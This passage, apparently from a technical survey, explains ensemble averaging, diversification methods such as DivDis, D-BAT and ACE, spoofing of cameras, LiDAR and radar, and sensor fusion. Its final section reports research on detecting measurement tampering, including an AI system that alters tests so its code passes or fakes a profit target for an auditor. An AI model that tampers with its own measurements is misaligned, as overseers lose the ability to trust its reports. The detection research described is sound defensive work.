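| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five other sets |
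|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| WiSE-FT with a less confident fine-tuned model | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the other sets. Averaging kept the ImageNet gain and raised accuracy on the other sets to 4.9 points above the original model's.

The researchers counted the images that both versions got wrong and the averaged model got right, then subtracted those that both versions got right and the averaged model got wrong. The second group made up only about 0.5% of images in every set. On the renditions, and on a set of photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the net share was larger than the averaged model's whole gain over the better single version, which was 1.1 points on the renditions and 2.4 points on the photographs. On the renditions, this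 benefit partly made up for images that one version had classified correctly and the averaged model got wrong.

The brown dog example is only an approximation, because WiSE-FT averages the models' weights rather than their outputs. In the theory of Lin and colleagues, averaging weights and averaging outputs give the same answers if the models share no features. If they share some, averaging the weights gives the shared features extra influence, which helps if most of them are core features. The researchers conjecture that most are. Their evidence that the two models use different features is indirect, since it comes partly from saliency maps.

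Averaging works less well if one member is much more confident than the other. If the second model's scores in the example were three times as large, (6, 0, 9), the average would be (4, 1.5, 4.5), and the ensemble would predict "camel". The fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident. On the photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers, it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was over 70%. Lin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with softened labels and blended images, which made the model less confident and produced the last row of the table. Reducing the original fine-tuned model's share of the average instead gave 64.1%, so much of the improvement seems to come from balancing the two models. But the researchers chose the best share separately for each test set, which a developer couldn't do.

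### When voting helps and when it makes things worse

Combining more models doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose that there are two classes and that each model relies on a different feature, which misleads it independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong if more than half of the models are wrong. For three models that are each wrong with probability q, this happens with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

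At q = 0.3, it is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%. At q = 0.6, it is 0.432 + 0.216, or 64.8%, so the vote is worse than a single model. More models strengthen both effects:

| Each model wrong | Three models | Eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

A model that relies on a spurious feature can easily be wrong more than half the time when the link between that feature and the class is reversed, as it is for colour in the Colored MNIST test images. Voting among such models would make their shared mistake more likely.

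With more than two classes, the wrong votes can split between different classes. If three models are each right 40% of the time and choose each of two wrong classes 30% of the time, a vote with ties broken at random is wrong 57.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a single model. This is why ensembles improve in Lin and colleagues' theory even though most of their spurious features indicate a wrong class. An attacker could prevent the split by making every feature indicate the same wrong class.

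The calculation also assumes independent errors. If one input in ten misleads every model, adding more models cannot bring the error below 10%. Shared errors are common, since networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same simple feature.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of shared features with two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. In one, each image has 32 coloured patches, and every patch has its own colour for each of the ten digits. In the other, all the patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. The colours match the digit perfectly in training, and in the test, each spurious feature takes a random colour with probability p. The members of an ensemble differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies were:

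| Members | 32 features, p = 0.7 | 32 features, p = 0.9 | One feature, p = 0.7 | One feature, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

With one spurious feature, adding networks to the ensemble made no difference. A rule that used only the colour would score 37% and 19%, so these networks seem to have ignored the digit altogether and made the same errors. With 32 features, the networks relied on different patches, so combining them could correct individual errors. Even then, 16 networks didn't use all the available evidence, since at p = 0.7 choosing the digit that most of the patches indicate would nearly always be right.

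### Checking an object's parts

A single classifier can also use several features by looking for an object's parts, such as a duck's bill, wings and feet, and then counting how many it finds. Unlike the background, these are core features, so a missing part is evidence against the class. The number of parts required determines how the classifier handles partial matches. Suppose that it looks for five parts and finds each one in 90% of real ducks, but also reports it by mistake in 20% of impostors. If these errors are independent:

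| Parts required | Real ducks accepted | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| at least 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| all 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% |

Requiring all five parts rejects nearly all impostors but also two in five real ducks, many of them perhaps because a foot is under water. Requiring only three or four allows for a hidden part and still rejects most impostors. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic because one network usually finds all the parts, so the same blur or adversarial change may affect several of them. This method offers no protection against a good decoy, which has all five parts.

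### An attacker can target every member at once

An adversarial example made for one member of an ensemble may not affect the others. But an attacker who knows all the members can treat the ensemble as one large network and search for a change to the input that raises the loss of the combined output.

The limit on the size of the change determines how much diversity helps. Take three linear classifiers that each use a separate third of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of 0.15 or −0.15. Suppose that each favours the right class by a score difference of 3. If every number may change by up to 8/255, an attacker can shift each classifier's score difference by

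1,024 × 0.15 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If the attacker changes only the first classifier's numbers, that classifier's difference falls to −1.8. The average is then (−1.8 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1.4, so the ensemble is still right. But the limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can also change the other two classifiers' numbers. All three differences are then −1.8, and the ensemble fails as easily as a single member, even though its members have no features in common.

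An ℓ₂ limit restricts the combined size of all the changes, so diversity does help. Fooling the average takes a change √3 (about 1.7) times as large as fooling one member. Physical attacks may be closer to this case if each additional false feature takes extra work.

Crawford and colleagues found that real networks also share many weaknesses to standard attacks at this limit, so an attacker may fool much of an ensemble without knowing its members. Testing an ensemble with examples made for a single member can make it look much safer than it is. A fair test needs examples optimised against the ensemble's combined output.

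### Training models to disagree

If diversity doesn't arise by chance, a developer can train for it. This takes a second set of images, without labels, in which the features sometimes come apart. For example, every labelled waterbird might stand on water and every labelled landbird on land, while some of the unlabelled birds stand on the wrong background. Training then minimises

Σⱼ (loss of model j on the labelled images) + λ · (agreement between the models on the unlabelled images)

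The first term makes every model fit the labels, and the second pushes the models towards different rules. One model may end up using the bird and another the background.

DivDis (Lee, Yao and Finn, *Diversify and Disambiguate*, 2022) trains the models to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images. Someone then chooses between the models, for example by using a few labels for the new images. D-BAT (*Agree to Disagree*, 2022) trains the models to disagree as often as possible. If two models give "waterbird" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their answers are sampled independently, they disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

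Both methods can work when the spurious feature matches the label in every labelled example. Lee, Yao and Finn expect group DRO and Just Train Twice to fail in that case, because those methods were designed for weaker correlations and don't use the unlabelled images. *Agree to Disagree* reports that several earlier methods did no better than standard training when the correlation was complete, but D-BAT did better.

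DivDis and D-BAT both depend on the mix rate, which is how often the features disagree in the unlabelled images. If the mix rate is 50%, the bird and the background are independent, which is the relationship DivDis is designed to find. If it is only 10% and the classes are equally common, the correct pair of rules, one based on the bird and one on the background, agrees on 90% of the images and shares 0.53 bits of information out of a possible 1. DivDis penalises the pair for that shared information, and D-BAT penalises it for agreeing so often, so either method may select a worse pair.

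*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes the same property with a "spurious ratio", the share of images on which the spurious rule agrees with the true label. When one of two rules is correct, this ratio equals 1 minus the mix rate. The study found that diversification methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, add that training models to disagree takes a lot of computation.

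Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to relax the assumption about the mix rate. Their method, ACE, requires only a lower bound on it. With two models, 1,000 unlabelled images and a bound of 10%, the basic version works as follows:

1. Both models learn to classify the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, the method calculates how likely the first model is to answer "waterbird" and the second "landbird", and how likely the reverse is.
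3. It selects the 50 images most likely to produce the first kind of disagreement and the 50 most likely to produce the second.
4. It trains both models to give those conflicting answers more confidently, and puts no pressure on them to disagree about the other 900.

For each kind of disagreement, with answers c₁ and c₂, the added loss is the average over its selected images of

ℓ(θ₁; x, c₁) + ℓ(θ₂; x, c₂)

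In practice, the method repeats the selection for every batch of images and gradually raises the bound to its chosen value.

On six image and text datasets in which the spurious feature always predicted the label, ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate. It did poorly with a bound of 50% when the true rate was lower. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as their assumptions suggest.

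Daniels and colleagues also used the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which the correlation has exceptions. All the methods had only the bird labels, and the researchers used test labels to decide which model counted as the bird classifier:

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
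| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

With the higher bound, ACE separated the two features well. Its second model classified backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy, although it was trained without background labels. The worst-group result is less impressive because the baseline was low. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.9% with standard training alone, so the improvement might be smaller in a well-tuned network.

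Choosing the bound is also difficult. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out data increases noticeably, but they used the true mix rates and test results to decide how large an increase counts as noticeable. They also point out that models can learn to disagree about something irrelevant and still classify the labelled images correctly.

### Asking a person which meaning was intended

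A disagreement between models can show that the labels were ambiguous. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, uses the term concept extrapolation for the wider problem of extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he proposes that an AI system that detects such a change should generate several possible interpretations of its training information. A person can then choose between them.

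Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, built the HappyFaces benchmark to test this. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it, and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without any label showing which is which. Either could be the right one, because the developer might have wanted to recognise emotions or to read text. A person can choose between them by labelling one smiling face marked "SAD", and the choice then applies to every similar image. A system that only detects unfamiliar inputs might need a person to label each one separately.

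The test images contain the four combinations in equal numbers. If both classifiers rely on the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so a method must average more than 75% to improve on that result. Aligned AI reported 92.5% for its method at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of about 90% for mix rates from 0 to 30%. These figures are weak evidence because the company had not yet published the method, and the six datasets in the later ACE study do not include HappyFaces.

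Fortune (2023) reported a related result for CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to go to the lower right of the screen instead of getting the coin. With ACE, the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to learn to seek it.

HappyFaces may be easier than the real problem, because its designers knew there were two features to separate. One could also sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, identify the two that appear in the labelled data, and assign labels to the other two in every possible way. That would work only if the number of features were known and the clusters were clear.

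Two readings may be far too few for real images. Armstrong acknowledges in the interview that counting two features is a human judgement. His example is images of two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see a top digit and a bottom digit, but any single curve of either zero is also enough to classify the image. He suggests that the unlabelled data can determine which of these hundreds of features matter. If many unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful readings are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If the digits are made of mismatched halves, other readings become useful.

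This is a reasonable answer, but it has two problems. First, the search gets harder as classifiers are added, since two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree in 2 ways, but ten can disagree in 1,022. Daniels and colleagues tested only pairs. Second, if two features always occur together in the unlabelled images, the method has no examples from which to learn to separate them, and an attacker may be the first person to produce an image in which they conflict.

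Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, a task that involves deliberate deception. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome. The measurements are always accurate in a trusted set of examples, but in an untrusted set, someone may have faked them to hide a bad outcome. The label can therefore mean either "the outcome was good" or "all the measurements looked good". On two text and code benchmarks, ACE identified fake good outcomes better than DivDis, but not as well as a specialised method that detects signs of tampering. On one benchmark, it came within 0.01 of that method's AUROC of 0.985. ACE did not use the separate measurements, so it might still be useful if an attacker kept them consistent with each other.

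## How are physical sensors deceived, and does a second sensor help?

A sensor records a physical signal, such as the light arriving from a certain direction, and a computer infers from that signal that a car or a face is present. Anyone who can produce the same signal in another way can cause a false detection, and doing so on purpose is called spoofing. Unlike adversarial changes to stored pixels, a spoofed signal has to work in the physical world, but it doesn't have to be small.

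A second kind of sensor measures features that a fake may lack. A painting of a car, for example, has a car's colours but a flat surface. How much the second sensor helps depends on how the system combines their readings and on whether one fake can deceive both sensors.

### What cameras, LiDAR and radar measure

A single camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction but not distance, so a small picture nearby can fill the same pixels as a large object far away.

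LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times their echoes. If c is the speed of light and an echo returns after a time Δt, the distance is

d = cΔt/2

An echo that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from 30 metres away. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a list of positions with the strength of each echo. A point cloud shows an object's shape but not its colours.

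Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance, direction and speed. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, notes that radar keeps working in fog and rain but shows less spatial detail than cameras or LiDAR.

| Sensor | Measures | What can imitate an object | What the imitation may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | brightness and colour | a printed or projected picture | depth |
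| LiDAR | distance and strength of echo | a dummy, a mirror, injected light | the right colours and markings |
| Radar | distance, direction and speed | a reflective object, an injected radio signal | a visible shape |

A decoy such as an inflatable car is a solid object, so it reflects the LiDAR's own pulses from the right places. With good paint it can also fool a camera, though a thermal camera might show no engine heat. An attacker can also inject a false signal without using any object. With radar, this can create a phantom obstacle, hide a real vehicle or change its apparent speed.

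Mirrors can deceive LiDAR because it calculates an object's position as if every pulse travelled out and back in a straight line. If a pulse travels 5 metres to a mirror, bounces 4 metres to a wall, and returns by the same route, the LiDAR registers an object 9 metres away in the direction of the mirror. This false object appears 4 metres behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide a real object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it.

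### Photographs, masks and living faces

In a presentation attack, someone shows a face-recognition system a photograph, a video on a screen or a mask instead of their own face. The eyes, nose and mouth in a photograph match those of the person pictured, and training a system only to tell people apart doesn't require it to detect whether a face is solid or alive.

Developers add checks for the missing features:

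- A depth sensor measures the shape of the face. This exposes a flat photograph or screen, but not a mask with the right shape.
- An infrared camera can detect that paper, screens and many mask materials look different from skin in infrared light. A mask made of a material that reflects infrared light as skin does can still pass.
- A liveness check looks for signs such as blinking or the slight colour changes caused by a pulse. A recorded video may contain these too, so some systems ask for a random action, such as turning the head to one side. A person wearing a mask can do that.

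Each check misses some fakes that another may catch, so a fake that passes all of them is harder to make. None of them reliably helps if the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false video directly to the software. The system then needs to verify that the data came from its own sensor.

Tests of these checks report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine faces that it rejects. An average over different fakes can mislead, just as average accuracy on Waterbirds can. If a test uses 900 photographs and 100 masks, and the system accepts 1% of the photographs and 30% of the masks, it accepts only 3.9% of the fakes overall. An attacker who knows this will use a mask, so the useful figure is the error rate for the most successful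 type of fake, though it doesn't cover types the test left out.

### The arithmetic of two sensors

Suppose that each of two sensors accepts a decoy with probability 0.1 and a real object with probability 0.95, and that their errors are independent. If the system requires both sensors to accept, the probabilities are

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a decoy, and 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 for a real object.

If either sensor is enough, they are

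1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for a decoy, and 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975 for a real object.

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false acceptances to a tenth of the single-sensor rate, but raises the share of real objects missed from 5% to about 10%. Accepting a match from either sensor does nearly the opposite, reducing misses but increasing false acceptances.

These figures describe ordinary decoys. An attacker who can fully control one sensor changes them:

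| Input | Sensor 1 alone | Both required | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary decoy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| real object | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9975 |
| decoy that always fools sensor 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| real object hidden from sensor 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| decoy built to fool both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a system reports an object only when both sensors detect it, an attacker can hide a real object by deceiving one sensor. If a detection by either sensor is enough, an attacker can create a phantom object by deceiving one. Neither rule prevents both attacks. A door lock can require both sensors to agree because someone wrongly rejected can try again, but a car can cause an accident either by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for nothing.

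The assumption of independence matters even more. If 5% of decoys are built to satisfy both sensors and the rest are ordinary, the rule that requires both accepts a decoy with probability

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 0.06, six times the original figure. Adding a third sensor with the same error rates would lower this only to 0.051 if the special decoys satisfied it too. Better sensors of the same kinds wouldn't bring it below 0.05 either. The only way to get lower is to measure something that the special decoys get wrong.

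Two different sensors are more likely to make independent errors than two networks given the same image, because the sensors measure different physical quantities. But a dirty windscreen or heavy rain can degrade the readings of both sensors.

### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one judgement. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches their results. For example, it may project the LiDAR detector's box around a car onto the camera image and compare it with the camera detector's box. The usual measure is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 60 pixels score 60/140, or 0.43, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as different objects. The designer has to decide whether the system should accept an object that either sensor detects or only one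 that both detect.

Early fusion combines the data before detection. A typical system calculates which pixel each LiDAR point falls on, attaches the image features from that pixel to the point, and gives the result to a single network. The network learns its own rule for combining the sensors, so the developer doesn't choose whether a detection requires both sensors or either one. The camera and LiDAR nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so simplicity bias may lead the network to rely mostly on whichever sensor is easier to use. A developer therefore can't assume that it checks one against the other.

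Some attacks on fused systems alter only one sensor's data. Khan and colleagues cite work by Cheng and others in which changes to the camera image alone disrupted detectors that also used LiDAR. They also cite the "frustum attack", which adds false LiDAR points without changing the camera image. The frustum is the region of space that projects onto one part of an image. If the false points lie in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away, they match what the camera shows. The image can't easily be used to rule them out because the camera doesn't measure distance. So even when both sensors detect a car in the same direction, only one of them may be measuring its distance.

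### How strong is the evidence on fusion attacks?

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found only seven that attacked fused systems. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Researchers who had shown an attack on one sensor often recommended fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop that attack. The review is therefore better evidence that the security of fusion is poorly tested than that fusion makes cars less secure.

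The best-known attempt to defeat two sensors with a single object is *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by Cao and colleagues (2021). Changing an object's shape affects both its LiDAR points and its appearance to a camera, so the researchers searched for shapes that neither detector would recognise. The attack hides a real obstacle rather than creating a phantom one. The researchers used recorded street scenes, driving simulators and real sensor recordings of 3D-printed objects, but they tested the consequences for driving only in simulation. The study is good evidence that one object can cause related errors in two different sensors, which the calculation with independent errors leaves out. A 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, also in the review, extended the idea to objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

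Experiments with mirrors give the clearest evidence from a real vehicle, but the system they tested detected objects with LiDAR alone. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. With a small area of mirror, the detector reported an unknown object where there was nothing. With larger areas, it reported a car, with 65% and then 74% confidence. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped for the phantom object in every successful attack.

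A mirror also removed a real traffic cone from the point cloud in every arrangement the researchers tried. The redirected pulses came back from the ground and looked like open road, so the system marked the space as free, which is harder to notice than a gap in the data. The researchers didn't let the car drive itself towards a hidden obstacle. The collisions they report, in which another car hits the braking car from behind, happened only in a simulator.

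Yahia and colleagues also tried a thermal camera. The mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle against the warmer road, and the place where LiDAR had detected a phantom car was no warmer than its surroundings. This is promising, but a real object at the same temperature as the road could look much like empty road, and hot weather reduces the contrast further. They described checking LiDAR against an ordinary camera only as a concept.

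Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied a more demanding attack, in which separate false signals make a camera and a LiDAR report the same phantom. They did not build the attack. Instead, they took 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, a collection of camera and LiDAR data from real streets, and pasted in both the image and the LiDAR points of a car or pedestrian at a matching position. They counted a success if the detector reported the right kind of object at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5:

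| Phantom | Attempts | Detected | Success rate | Mean confidence when detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

The 85.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a road, because it applies only once the attacker has produced convincing, well-aligned signals in both sensors, which is the difficult part. Sunlight, the car's movement and the camera's infrared filter could all interfere. The detector was also meant to recognise cars and pedestrians, so it is unsurprising that it recognised realistic copies of them.

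The experiment also lacks a control. Khan and Hasan report no success rate for adding only the LiDAR points or only the image. Their detector is based on PointPillars, a network designed for point clouds, so the false LiDAR points alone might have been enough. The result therefore can't show that agreement between the sensors caused the detections. It does illustrate a logical limit of sensor fusion, since a check for agreement can't detect false signals that agree.

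### Consistency checks and harmless disagreement

A system can also check whether its sensor readings are plausible. It can compare sensors, for example by checking whether an object detected by LiDAR also appears in the camera image. It can also compare readings over time to check whether an object moves as a real one would. If a car approaches at 30 metres per second and the LiDAR scans ten times a second, the car comes 3 metres closer between scans. If that car first appears 10 metres away on an open road, the detection is suspicious, because the previous scan should have shown the car at 13 metres.

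But a child who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly. At night, LiDAR may detect a pedestrian in dark clothes whom the camera misses. An obstacle may also block one sensor's view but not another's, because they are mounted in different places on the car. None of these cases involves an attack, and treating the detections as fakes could be fatal.

False alarms are also likely to be much more common than attacks. Suppose a car encounters 10,000 objects a day and its sensors disagree about 0.1% of them in daylight. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 for every attack if attacks happen once a year. If the sensors disagree about 5% of objects at night, 10,000 objects would produce 500 false alarms. Waiting for a disagreement to last several scans removes random errors, but disagreements caused by darkness or parked vans can last that long too. Making the check more tolerant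 at night reduces the false alarms, but it also gives an attacker a reason to wait until dark.

A better check must account for each sensor's field of view, the region it can currently see. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, point out that without an accurate estimate of this region, a system can mistake hidden objects for attacks. A simple method is to treat the farthest LiDAR echo in each direction as the region's limit. Anything beyond that limit may be hidden, so its absence from the data isn't suspicious.

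This estimate relies on the same data that an attacker may have manipulated. False points beyond a wall make the system treat the area behind the wall as visible. If another car then reports a real pedestrian there, the report looks false because the first car's LiDAR supposedly covers that area but did not detect the pedestrian. Hallyburton and colleagues found that adding up to 150 false points, fewer than published attacks have achieved, badly distorted simple estimates.

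They therefore trained a network to estimate the field of view from both normal and manipulated point clouds. To measure its uncertainty, they ran it several times on the same input with different random parts of the network switched off. Large differences between the results can signal a kind of attack absent from training. They report that the network resisted the attacks and worked across several environments. But they added the false points to simulated and recorded data, so the results don't show how the method would handle an attack on a working sensor. As they note about simple filters, an attacker who knows the defence can also shape the false points to resemble real objects.

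### When every measurement agrees because all were manipulated

Consistency checks need at least one measurement that hasn't been tampered with, because an attacker who controls every measurement can make a fake look as consistent as the real thing. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study this problem for AI systems that learn from measurements of their own success. Such a system might learn to manipulate the measurements instead of achieving the intended outcome. For instance, a program that writes code might alter the tests so that they pass.

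As in the ACE tests, some of the data is trusted and some is not. The trusted data comes from situations simple enough for people to rule out tampering. The untrusted data includes "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive but the outcome is bad, and nobody knows which cases these are. For a car, the trusted data might come from a guarded test track and the untrusted data from public streets.

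The detector's task is to score real positives higher than fake ones, and the AUROC measures how well it does this. A rule that only checks whether all the measurements are positive gives both kinds the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

All four of the study's datasets consist of text or computer code, with no images or sensor readings:

- In the diamond dataset, short programs describe a vault, a robber and someone protecting the vault. Three measurements check the greatest shine and hardness of the contents and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock is left behind, and altered code fakes the other two measurements.
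- In the generated stories, an AI system plans to reach a profit target or to make it look as if it had. The measurements are what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the record of transactions. GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged both the measurements and the truth.
- In the text-properties dataset, a model has to predict whether a text meets a certain condition. Meeting it triggers edits that the measurements detect, but edits triggered by other conditions can look similar.
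- In the function-correctness dataset, a program may pass all its tests and still be wrong.

The untrusted training data for the diamond task contain 40% real positives, 10% fake positives, 35% examples in which every measurement is negative, and 15% in which the measurements disagree. This last group is especially useful because it can include failed attempts at tampering. For example, if someone replaces the picture from one security camera but not the other, the two pictures contradict each other. A detector might learn from such failures what tampering looks like and then recognise successful tampering.

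A more skilled attacker leaves fewer failed attempts to learn from for each success. Suppose the diamond is gone and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of faking each of three measurements. All three fakes succeed in 12.5% of attempts, and the measurements disagree in 75%. If the chance is 95%, all three fakes succeed in 85.7% of attempts, and the measurements disagree in 14.2%.

Roger and colleagues begin with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. They hope that, to predict them well, the model has to represent what really happened, so a detector could extract that information from its internal features. They compare four main ways to do this:

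1. *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a linear classifier to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. It then applies the classifier to examples in which every measurement is positive.
2. *Dirtiness probing* trains a classifier to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look more unusual than real positives.
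3. *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a classifier on the trusted examples. What remains may reflect the actual outcome.
4. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model but leaves out untrusted examples with a negative measurement when teaching it the overall result. This gives it less reason to connect signs of tampering with that result.

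On the diamond data, all four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's main results describe a large gap between these methods and a detector trained with the true labels, but a summary table describes nearly equal performance. On the generated stories, the three probing methods improved on the baselines, and looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was still far from perfect. Some baselines had an AUROC well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank fakes above real examples.

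The other two datasets were harder. Looking for evidence of tampering helped on the text-properties data but fell well short of a detector trained with the true labels. On the function-correctness data, no method clearly improved on the simplest baselines. The model predicted the measurements there poorly, so it may not have contained the information the detectors needed. Both datasets also lack strong evidence of failed tampering, because measurements can disagree without any tampering. A wrong program, for example, often passes some tests and fails others. Darkness and obstacles create the same difficulty for checks between sensors.

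The researchers added the tampering to the data themselves, and it did not adapt to avoid detection. They also used the true labels to choose which methods to include in the main part of the paper, so the selection may be somewhat favourable.

ACE, which Daniels and colleagues later tried on this task, doesn't need failed attempts that leave the measurements in conflict, but it needs untrusted examples in which good measurements and good outcomes don't coincide. Its tampering tests also used only text and code, so neither approach has yet been shown to work on camera, LiDAR or radar data.
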